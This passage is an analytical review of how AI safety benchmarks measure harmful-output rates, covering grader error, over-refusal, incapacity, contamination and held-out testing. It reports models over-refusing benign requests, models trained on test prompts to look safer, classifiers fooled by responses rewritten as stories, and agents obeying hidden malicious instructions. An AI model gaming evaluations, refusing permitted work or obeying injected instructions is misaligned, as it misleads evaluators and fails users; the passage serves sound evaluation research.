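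The prompts only partly explain the low correlations with SALAD-Bench. Its grader gave each response a probability of being unsafe, and Shaik and colleagues converted these probabilities into the three labels using different cutoffs for each model. Two models could therefore get different labels for the same probability. The researchers also allowed shorter responses on SALAD-Bench. The correlation of 0.83 is better evidence about prompts because GPT-4o graded both sets. It suggests that fairly different sets of prompts can still produce similar rankings.

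Even within one set of tests, a model's rank could depend on how ambiguous responses were counted. For 16 of the models, GPT-4o marked 55% of HarmBench responses as ambiguous, compared with 6% on Simple Safety Tests. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with ambiguous responses counted as harmful, safe or something in between, and with them excluded. A model's position varied by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and by less than one place on Simple Safety Tests.

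The 16 models gave harmful responses more often to simpler prompts. GPT-4o marked about 7% of their responses as harmful on HarmBench and nearly half on Simple Safety Tests. This is probably because small models can follow a short request more easily than a complicated one.

Shaik and colleagues link ambiguous verdicts to complex prompts. They measured six properties of each prompt, including length, reading level and number of instructions, and six properties of each reply. But the six strongest correlations with ambiguity all involve the replies. Ambiguous verdicts were more common when replies were long, less fluent and dense with content words. They were less common when replies were coherent, stayed close to the prompt's meaning and used rarer vocabulary. The evidence for prompt complexity comes more from comparing Simple Safety Tests with the other sets, which also differ from it in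 topic and in what counts as ambiguous. Larger models received far fewer ambiguous verdicts on AirBench, so the problem may matter much less for them.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared more benchmarks and a wider range of models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for their main analysis. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. For refusal of harmful requests, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were close to zero or negative.

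Some of this disagreement comes from the form of the test. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice tests, free-response tests scored by matching a set answer, and free-response tests graded by a language model. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response tests of refusal. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as proof that a benchmark is bad, since "refusal" may cover several different behaviours.

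They also dropped benchmarks on which the best model scored little better than the middle one, and stopped collecting data on SALAD-Bench early for this reason. Yet the small models that Shaik and colleagues tested had harmful-output rates on SALAD-Bench ranging from 3% to 47%. The two studies graded responses differently, but the contrast suggests that a set of prompts can be too easy for one group of models and still distinguish between models in another.

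Agreement is also weak among benchmarks for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between three benchmarks on the same 18 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks and finds no significant correlation between any two rankings after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some disagreement is expected, because one benchmark tests harmful requests from users, two test malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and the fourth tests pressure to break rules in pursuit of a goal. Twelve models are also too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

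A small sample of models can suggest a relationship that isn't there. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two measures had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work by Perlitz and colleagues showing that agreement between benchmarks depends on which models are compared, how many there are, and whether the comparison covers the whole ranking or only the top.

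### Which weights to use

Xie and colleagues gave the categories in their benchmark equal weight because failures in neglected categories can be as severe as failures in common ones. Equal weights also need no data on what users ask, which outside researchers seldom have. The main objection is that the score then depends on how someone divided up the categories, as professional advice in SORRY-Bench illustrates. Also, nobody has shown that failures in different categories do equal damage.

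Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of request by how common those requests are in real use. This makes the harmful-output rate an estimate of what users encounter. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and WildChat, a public dataset of about one million ChatGPT conversations. In a benchmark, the model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate prompts. Hate prompts were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, so the estimated frequency of hateful responses was about six times that of harmful responses to self-harm prompts.

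Weighting prompts by traffic ignores the severity of the harm. If weapons requests make up one in 100,000 prompts, a model that answers every one of them adds only 0.001 percentage points to its overall rate. Yu and colleagues therefore add severity weights in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, but the number of users still has a large effect on the results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because Yu and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of use and Claude had 3%. This estimate is useful to a health official deciding where to act first, but it could mislead a parent choosing between the two models.

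Testers can avoid choosing weights by reporting each category separately. Readers can then see where a model is weak and choose weights that suit their purpose. A bank can ignore sexual content, for example, and a school can give extra weight to self-harm. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench for reporting a single attack success rate across very different harms, which hides these distinctions.

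Separate rates often don't show which model is safer overall, and each one is based on fewer prompts. With one response to each of SORRY-Bench's 10 prompts per category, a single changed verdict moves a category's rate by 10 percentage points. A buyer who has to pick one model also has to weight the categories, and may do so without noticing. Testers can help by publishing the category rates and the weights at which the ranking changes. For A and B, they would report that A is safer if hate counts for more than 60% of the total, and B is safer if it counts for less.

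## How responses are judged harmful

A harmful-output rate depends on how the grader turns a written policy into a yes-or-no label, even when the prompts and weights are fixed. The tester has to write instructions for the grader, decide what the grader will see, and choose a threshold between acceptable and violating responses.

### From a policy to a label

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) divides grading into two steps. The grader identifies a text's hazard category and severity, then checks whether the policy allows that combination. Under the paper's policy, "women have historically been discriminated against" falls under violence and hate, but the correct label is "safe" because the sentence is neutral information of low severity. A grader can misread the text, misapply the policy, or both.

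Many graders score responses on a scale and need a cutoff for what counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) used five levels, from an explained refusal (1) to full compliance with a harmful request (5), and counted 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 covers responses that give some relevant information with heavy caveats or missing steps. A tester who cared only about usable instructions might count only 4 and 5. The human labellers judged whether the model complied, not whether its answer would work, so malicious code that doesn't run could count as harmful. This standard suits a test of refusals, but it overstates how often users get something dangerous.

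Middle scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In the tests that Shaik and colleagues ran, the "ambiguous" label can mean harmless nonsense on HarmBench but a possibly unsafe response on Simple Safety Tests.

The label also depends on what the grader sees. "Yes, that amount is enough" could be about flour or poison, so a grader who sees only the response can't judge it. The whole conversation shows what the user asked and whether a dangerous plan built up over several turns. Some testers also include the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. A trace can show that a misleading answer was deliberate, but users may never see it, so a grader who counts its contents measures more than the harm in the reply.

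Graders sometimes need information that isn't in the conversation to judge whether a response is harmful. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 automated graders 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, which the graders were unlikely to know. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised their average F1 score by 0.06.

### People, classifiers and general models

Human graders are the usual standard for judging other graders, but they are slow and expensive. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid others to label 4,272 more. The paid labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and when the researchers checked 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels. At the social media company Pinterest, replacing human reviewers with a language model made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam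 and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

An automated grader can be a fine-tuned classifier, which is a model trained further on labelled examples of harmful and acceptable text, or a general-purpose model given written grading instructions. A classifier is often small and takes little compute to run, but training largely fixes its standard for harm. A general-purpose model should be easier to adapt, since a tester can give it a new policy.

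In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on 50 harmful and 50 acceptable responses. They then had a language model rewrite each response as a story without changing its meaning. Human labels for the rewritten responses matched those for the originals, but the classifiers' errors changed.

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed | Missed when rewritten | Acceptable responses flagged | Flagged when rewritten |
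|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each response accounts for 2 percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the 24-point increase for the HarmBench classifier is harder to dismiss. A model that tends to answer in stories could get a lower harmful-output rate from this classifier without being any safer.

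General models can be sensitive to presentation too. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added text around 600 replies without changing the replies themselves. The added text changed many verdicts from some of their eight graders and almost none from others.

Schwinn and colleagues found even larger errors on responses to deliberate attacks. They tested four classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. When the attack was simply to ask for something harmful, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from Gemma 27B. Changing the cutoff didn't solve the problem. Another classifier scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

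These cases were unusually hard because, to save labour, the researchers had people label only responses that a separate automated grader had already flagged. Of those 6,642 responses, 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The classifiers would probably do much better on a full set of responses, which would include many plain refusals. But the errors still matter for tests that make many attempts and count any flagged response as a success. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one in a set of 100. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack based on many attempts had the highest success rate before they adjusted for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

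### Whose standard the grader applies

A better grader can't settle some disagreements about harm, because people want different policies. Alloula and colleagues give the example of alcohol, which is an unsafe topic in many Arabic-speaking countries and an ordinary one elsewhere. A journalist may need a chatbot that can describe violence in detail, while a school may not want one.

Alloula and colleagues tested whether automated graders follow the policy they receive by changing that policy. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a hazard as unsafe, even in a question like "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" On prompts in four languages, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their labels but changed only about 5%. They also did about as well without the original policy as with it.

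Most of the graders correctly applied an arbitrary rule that only ball sports were unsafe. They were more than twice as responsive to the changed policies when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". This suggests that their training had tied the words "safe" and "unsafe" to a fixed standard, which the instructions only partly overrode. The experiments mostly involved labelling users' prompts, but Alloula and colleagues report consistent results for responses. A company with an unusual policy could therefore publish a harmful-output rate that mostly reflects the standard of whoever trained its grader.

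People can also disagree about how to apply the same policy. A majority vote among three raters labels a response harmful whether all three flag it or only two do. If each rater has an even chance of flagging a borderline response, its final label is also left to chance. Publishing the share of divided votes would show how much of a harmful-output rate depends on such cases.

### Twelve versions of the same instructions

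*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) found that rewording the grading instructions changed the harmful-output rate even though the definition of harm stayed the same. Zhang collected six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench prompts and had a single grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label them under 12 versions of the instructions. In every version, a response was harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that enabled the requested behaviour.

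Zhang wrote 12 versions of the grader's instructions. In half of them, the grader had to assess the response claim by claim, and in the other half it had to give one overall judgment. Half gave the grader an expert persona, and half used neutral language. Each of the four combinations had three differently worded versions.

DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 versions, and from 13.3% to 33.3% across the three that combined claim-by-claim grading with an expert persona. Of those three, the version with the 13.3% rate called the grader an "expert in AI safety assessment", and the one with the 33.3% rate called it a "seasoned content safety specialist", though their wording also differed in other ways.

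The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points. Rewording alone produced a gap of 10.8 points, measured within the combination that varied most for each model. The deliberate differences in method had smaller average effects. The mean rate was 13.6% with overall judgments and 10.7% with claim-by-claim grading. It was 12.9% with neutral language and 11.4% with a persona.

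The wording affected some models and topics far more than others. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, but models with similar rates sometimes changed order. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Sonnet also graded its own responses, which makes its rank harder to interpret.

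Rates for copyright prompts varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. Most of the effect therefore probably came from disagreement over copyright, and a test without copyright prompts might be much less sensitive to wording.

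Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version was most accurate. But it shows that testers should publish their exact instructions, because a difference of a few points between results from two sets of instructions may not reflect any difference between the models.

### Correcting the rate for grader error

If a tester has human labels for some responses, the grader's error rates can be used to correct the overall result. Sensitivity is the share of truly violating responses that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes, so the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. Flags come from both groups:

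observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of responses, the corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. This grader overestimates true rates below one third, because false alarms then outnumber missed violations, and underestimates rates above that.

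Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. The algebra is the same for harmful and acceptable responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test responses and 200 human-labelled ones. Their 95% confidence intervals for the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

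The correction adds uncertainty because the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity. When Lee and colleagues applied it to human preferences between chatbots, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven graders they examined on that task, estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels would have given a less variable result. The correction can do better with a more accurate grader or an easier task.

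The correction also fails when the grader is close to guessing. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. When the denominator is 0.1, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes 10 points in the corrected rate.

Testers can also get misleading results by using one set of grader error rates for several models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology exam questions. The correction's denominator was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's, so the grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers. In one comparison, using shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations, correcting with shared rates sometimes made a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected.

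Fiedler had better results with a method that uses human labels for each model separately. In its simplest form, the method adds the average difference between human and grader labels to the observed rate. But Lee and colleagues show that this estimate is biased if violations are more common in the human-labelled sample than in the test, which is likely when testers deliberately collect difficult cases. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids that bias as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Testers with enough resources should therefore have people label a random sample of each model's responses.

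### When violations are rare

A grader that works well on a benchmark can be almost useless on ordinary traffic, where violations are much less common. Suppose 0.1% of responses truly violate the policy, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 responses, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
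| Acceptable | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is about 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate of 0.1%, and only about 8% of the flags are correct. Because most flags are false alarms, a new model that halved the true rate to 0.05% would lower the observed rate only to about 1.04%.

On a benchmark where 20% of responses violate the policy, the same grader would flag 18.8% of responses, and about 96% of those flags would be correct. Its error rates may also differ on ordinary traffic. Many acceptable responses on a benchmark are plain refusals, which are easy to grade correctly. Ordinary traffic includes crime fiction, medical questions and history homework, where acceptable responses can look much more like violations.

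The correction gives the true rate of 0.1% if the tester knows the error rates exactly, but a small error in the assumed specificity can change the result greatly. If the tester believes that specificity is 99.1% when it is really 99%, the corrected rate is about 0.21%, roughly twice the true rate. If the tester believes it is 98.9%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Even if the tester estimated specificity from 10,000 responses that humans had labelled acceptable, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the true rate.

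Companies that grade real traffic have run into problems with false positives. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Pinterest therefore designs its grading instructions mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping sensitivity acceptable. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that at MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 automated graders, even a 1% false-positive rate buried the real failures and overwhelmed the analysts reviewing the flags.

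### What human review can repair

Two-stage review removes most false alarms. An automated grader screens every response, and people check only the ones it flags. In the example above, they would check 1,089 responses instead of 100,000 and, if they made no mistakes, find the 90 real violations among them. The estimated rate would be 0.09%, or 0.1% after dividing by the grader's sensitivity.

Reviewers make mistakes, and these mistakes matter because so many flags are false. If reviewers wrongly upheld 5% of the 999 false alarms, they would add about 50 false violations to the 90 real ones. Having several experts check each upheld flag would help, and is feasible because few responses reach that stage.

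A second automated grader is cheaper than a person. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, both would flag only about 10 harmless responses, along with 81 real violations. But graders often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that when all the other classifiers mislabelled a response, the remaining one was much more likely than usual to be wrong. MLCommons' use of several graders for AILuminate therefore offers less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

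Reviewing flagged responses can't reveal violations the grader missed, so people also have to check a random sample of the responses it passed. Only 10 of the 98,911 passed responses in the example are violations, so a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 90% of the time. If it contained one, the tester would estimate about 99 missed violations, which would roughly double the total.

Sampling risky responses more often makes better use of the reviewers' time. Pinterest gives each item a risk score and is more likely to select items with high scores or many views. It then weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item 20 times as likely to be chosen counts a twentieth as much. This keeps the estimate representative even if the risk scores are poor, though poor scores make it less precise. The reviewers' labels on the same sample can also help estimate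 the grader's sensitivity and specificity on current traffic.

When its measured rate rises unexpectedly, Pinterest grades the same sample again and sends the flagged items that most influence the estimate to policy experts. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives are usually borderline content rather than plainly harmless material, so a rise caused by grader error may still point to content that users dislike. Pinterest still counts those items as grading errors because the rate is meant to measure breaches of the written policy.

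## Low rates that come from refusal, incapacity or training on the test

A harmful-output rate can fall without a matching gain in safety, even when the grader makes no mistakes. A chatbot may refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones, or be too weak to give harmful help that works. Its developer may also have trained it on the test prompts.

### Refusing too much

A system that refuses every request has a harmful-output rate of zero. If a developer instead makes a model with rate R refuse a random fraction q of all requests, its rate falls to (1 − q)R. With q at 50%, a rate of 8% becomes 4%, but the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the added refusals block half of all harmless requests.

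Testers can detect when a low rate comes from refusal by also measuring over-refusal, or how often a model declines requests that are safe to answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, and another sets a crime in a video game. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing safe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

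The researchers labelled every response by hand as a full answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal, which mixes the two.

| System | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Unsafe prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original instructions | 59.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 without them | 29.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 18.8% | 3.5% |
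| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 0.5% |

Removing Llama 2's instructions halved its over-refusal, but its harmful-output rate was zero with and without them, so measuring only that rate would not have shown the change. Partial refusals of unsafe prompts are hard to classify because some open with a refusal and then answer anyway. Counting all of them as violations would raise Mistral 7B's rate from 64% to 76.5%.

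Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause of over-refusal is lexical overfitting, where a model reacts to words such as "kill" and ignores what the sentence means. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put violence in a safe setting, usually after recognising that the setting was a game or a sport.

An over-refusal rate also depends on its grader. The researchers tried a simple program that looked for stock refusal phrases, and it counted GPT-4's condolences about a dead hamster as a refusal because they began with "I'm sorry". The program gave GPT-4 an over-refusal rate of 13.2%, compared with 8.4% from grading by hand.

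### Paired figures for newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* includes a rerun of XSTest on up to 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Each refused between 83% and 100% of the unsafe prompts. The models differed much more in over-refusal, refusing between 0% and 60% of the harmless prompts. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, followed by o3-mini at 30%, and no other model exceeded 15%.

The same study shows that the headline score of the R-Judge benchmark, F1, gives too little credit for handling harmless cases correctly. In R-Judge, models label recorded agent interactions as safe or unsafe. About 53% of the interactions are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe interactions to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe cases, gives the constant answer only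 0.5.

Anthropic's system cards report both harmful-response and over-refusal rates, which sometimes moved in opposite directions in 2026. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful responses to 0.73% of harmful requests and refused 0.71% of benign ones, while Claude Mythos Preview gave harmful responses to 2.16% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of benign ones. Requests about illegal drugs accounted for nearly all of the increase in harmful responses.

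Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. A model can have a low harmful-output rate without refusing many legitimate requests. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as having a high harmless response rate and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

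These over-refusal rates are far below those on XSTest, but the prompts differ, so the gap does not measure progress. Even small over-refusal rates can be informative once a test of harmful requests is saturated. In *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, thezvi calls the benign refusal rate "the real test" for that model. The rate was 0.23%, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1, and the refusals were mainly on topics such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

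Some refusals come from the safeguards around a model. Anthropic says the classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some benign uses because the company wants a wide safety margin on cybersecurity. A test of the model without its classifiers would miss those refusals.

### Too weak to do harm

A model that tries to help with a harmful request may fail. Some graders count any attempt as a violation, while others count only usable help. If a model attempts a share w of harmful requests and a share c of those attempts are usable, the first kind of grader reports w and the second reports w × c. The two kinds of grader can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

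| | Requests attempted (w) | Attempts that are usable (c) | Usable help (w × c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Strong model | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The weak model currently gives usable harmful help less often, but it rarely refuses. If its developer improved its general knowledge until 60% of its attempts were usable, its rate of usable help would rise from 4% to 48% even if it refused just as often. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about real models, noting that GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

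*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a grader that gives full marks only to specific information that fully answers the forbidden request. The paper reports that earlier automated graders greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so it complied but gave poor answers.

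Later evidence favours this design. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six graders built on the same language model. The two that agreed best with human labels were the StrongREJECT grader, which checks for refusal separately from how specific and convincing the answer is, and a grader that splits each request into smaller criteria. Graders that gave a single overall verdict agreed less well. But a convincing answer can be wrong, so a grader like StrongREJECT may still count help that would fail in practice.

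A developer checking whether safety training worked should still count a model's attempts to give harmful help, including failed ones, because a more capable successor may succeed. Publishing both the rate of attempts and the rate of usable help would show readers which had changed.

Tests of agents can fail to distinguish refusal from incapacity. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. Its AgentHarm score does not show how often it refused and how often it tried and failed. Weak models don't always appear safe, though. Mistral Nemo had the lowest science score but was among the less safe models on AgentHarm.

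Another benchmark in the study, InjecAgent, tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Only 116 of Llama 3.1 8B's 300 outputs were valid. The model's safety score was 74% if the invalid outputs counted as safe, 32% if the tester left them out, and 12% if they counted as successful attacks. For GPT-4.1, which produced 280 valid outputs, the score stayed between 81% and 88%.

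### Whether safety scores track capability

If incapacity can lower a harmful-output rate, the rate might rise as models become more capable. Other safety measures might improve just because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on a range of safety benchmarks tracked capability. They call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing".

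The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. They calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capability score. This component captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

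| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
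| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely followed capability, so a developer could improve them just by training a larger model. This criticism does not fit harmful-output rates well. On HarmBench, more capable models resisted slightly fewer attacks, so greater capability would not have improved the score. WMDP safety scores have a strong negative correlation with capability, almost by construction, because correct answers to questions about dangerous subjects count as unsafe.

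A weak correlation doesn't rule out an effect of capability. More capable models may give more usable help when they comply, but their developers may also have trained them to comply less often, and the two effects can cancel out. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* returned to the question in 2026 with newer models and a different measure of capability, the average of two knowledge tests. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The change from the slightly negative correlations of 2024 could also be due to the new prompts and grader.

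Models with similar capability still differed greatly in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Among the more capable ones, scores ran from 0.45 to 0.99, where 1 is safest. After adjusting for capability, the researchers found a correlation of 0.72 between these scores and scores on AgentHarm. This suggests that tests of harmful compliance measure something in common besides general knowledge. But that correlation is based on 19 models, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, and the researchers call all their analyses exploratory.

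### Training on the test

Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (89%) used fixed data. A model trained on large amounts of internet text may have already seen these benchmarks' prompts, a problem researchers call contamination. A developer can also train a model to refuse prompts that closely resemble a public test. Either way, the harmful-output rate on the test can fall while the rate on other harmful requests stays the same.

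Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes refusing particular wordings of a request from avoiding the harm however someone asks for it. Citing earlier studies, she argues that a model that refuses one wording can still produce the harmful output when testers reword or translate the request, or try a kind of attack that is new to the model.

In a small example from XSTest, Mistral 7B with its safety instructions refused to justify discrimination against several groups, including Romani people, but readily complied with nearly identical requests about trans and disabled people. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, half of the 22 models refused every harmful request in one published jailbreak format, but none had a perfect score averaged over three formats. Some of that drop is automatic, since a perfect average requires a perfect score on all three.

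None of this proves that the models had trained on the tests. A model can be sensitive to the wording of prompts it has never seen, and poor command of a language can change its responses, as it did for Mistral 7B in Tamil. The problem also varies between models. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview's results differed little across seven languages.

A cleaner check is to compare a model's rate on public prompts with its rate on unreleased, held-out ones, much as MLCommons can do with its reserve prompts for AILuminate. The same writers need to produce both sets from the same instructions, or a gap between the rates may only mean that one set is harder. Suppose a model's rate is 1% on the public set and 4% on a matching held-out set. If rewording the public prompts also raises the rate to about 4%, the model has probably learned their wording. Small gaps take many prompts to detect.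 Kaur calculates that distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) takes about 3,700 prompts in each set.

A held-out test set can give a misleadingly low rate if a developer uses it repeatedly, even if the prompts stay secret. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 1,000 hidden prompts, and every version has a true rate of 1%. If their failures are independent, the best version will score about 0.5% on average. The developer can then publish a rate about half the true one, although the chosen version is no safer than the others and never trained on the prompts.

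### What better tests can repair

A defender of harmful-output rates could reply that these are faults of particular benchmarks, not of the definition. This is mostly right for contamination, because the definition refers to a whole distribution of prompts, and a set the model has learned no longer represents it. Fresh prompts fix this if testers keep replacing them and limit how often developers see the results. Fresh prompts would not help if a model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

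Defining safety by the harmful-output rate alone does not penalize over-refusal. Adding safe prompts to the test does not help, because a refusal normally counts as non-violating whatever the user asked. A tester could change the policy to count unhelpful refusals as violations, which makes sense when the user is in a mental health crisis. For most other requests, this would make "harmful" too broad, and a separate over-refusal rate is clearer. That rate also needs new prompts, since a developer can train on the safe half of XSTest as easily as on the unsafe half.

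Adding a second rate doesn't settle how much each kind of error matters. Röttger and colleagues think some over-refusal is worth accepting if it makes a model much safer, since a needless refusal does not obviously cause harm. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, Claude Mythos Preview does better than Opus 4.6 on the figures above only if a needless refusal is at least 2.2 times as bad as a harmful response. With 100 benign requests for every harmful one, it does better if a needless refusal is more than about a forty-fifth as bad.

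A low rate that comes from incapacity can be accurate, since a model that cannot explain how to make a weapon does not help anyone make one. But if the rate counts only usable help, it may rise after the developer improves the model or connects it to better tools. Separately counting the model's attempts to comply with harmful requests, including failed ones, gives some warning of this. However, a weak model may not understand the requests that its successor will have to refuse, so each new version needs its own test.

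## Rates per harmful request and rates over all traffic

Benchmarks and system cards mostly give conditional rates, because testers choose harmful or difficult prompts. The unconditional rate measures how often a chatbot's users receive a violating response. Converting one rate to the other is simple arithmetic, but it requires knowing what users ask for, and people outside the company rarely know that.

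### How the two rates are related

Sort all requests into K kinds. Let t₁ be the share of traffic that belongs to the first kind and c₁ the conditional rate for that kind, and so on. The unconditional rate is then

R = t₁c₁ + t₂c₂ + … + t_K c_K

A benchmark's overall score has the same form, but its designers choose the weights, while here the users do. The kinds must also cover all traffic, so at least one of them consists of benign requests. A model can break the policy in answer to those too, for example by encouraging a delusion that a user mentions while asking about something else. With just two kinds, the formula becomes

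R = h × a + (1 − h) × b

where h is the share of harmful requests, a is the rate of violating responses to them, and b is the rate for benign requests.

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the model violates the policy on 5% of those and 0.02% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful and produce 50 violating responses. The other 99,000 produce about 20, for a total of about 70. The table shows what happens when the users or the model change.

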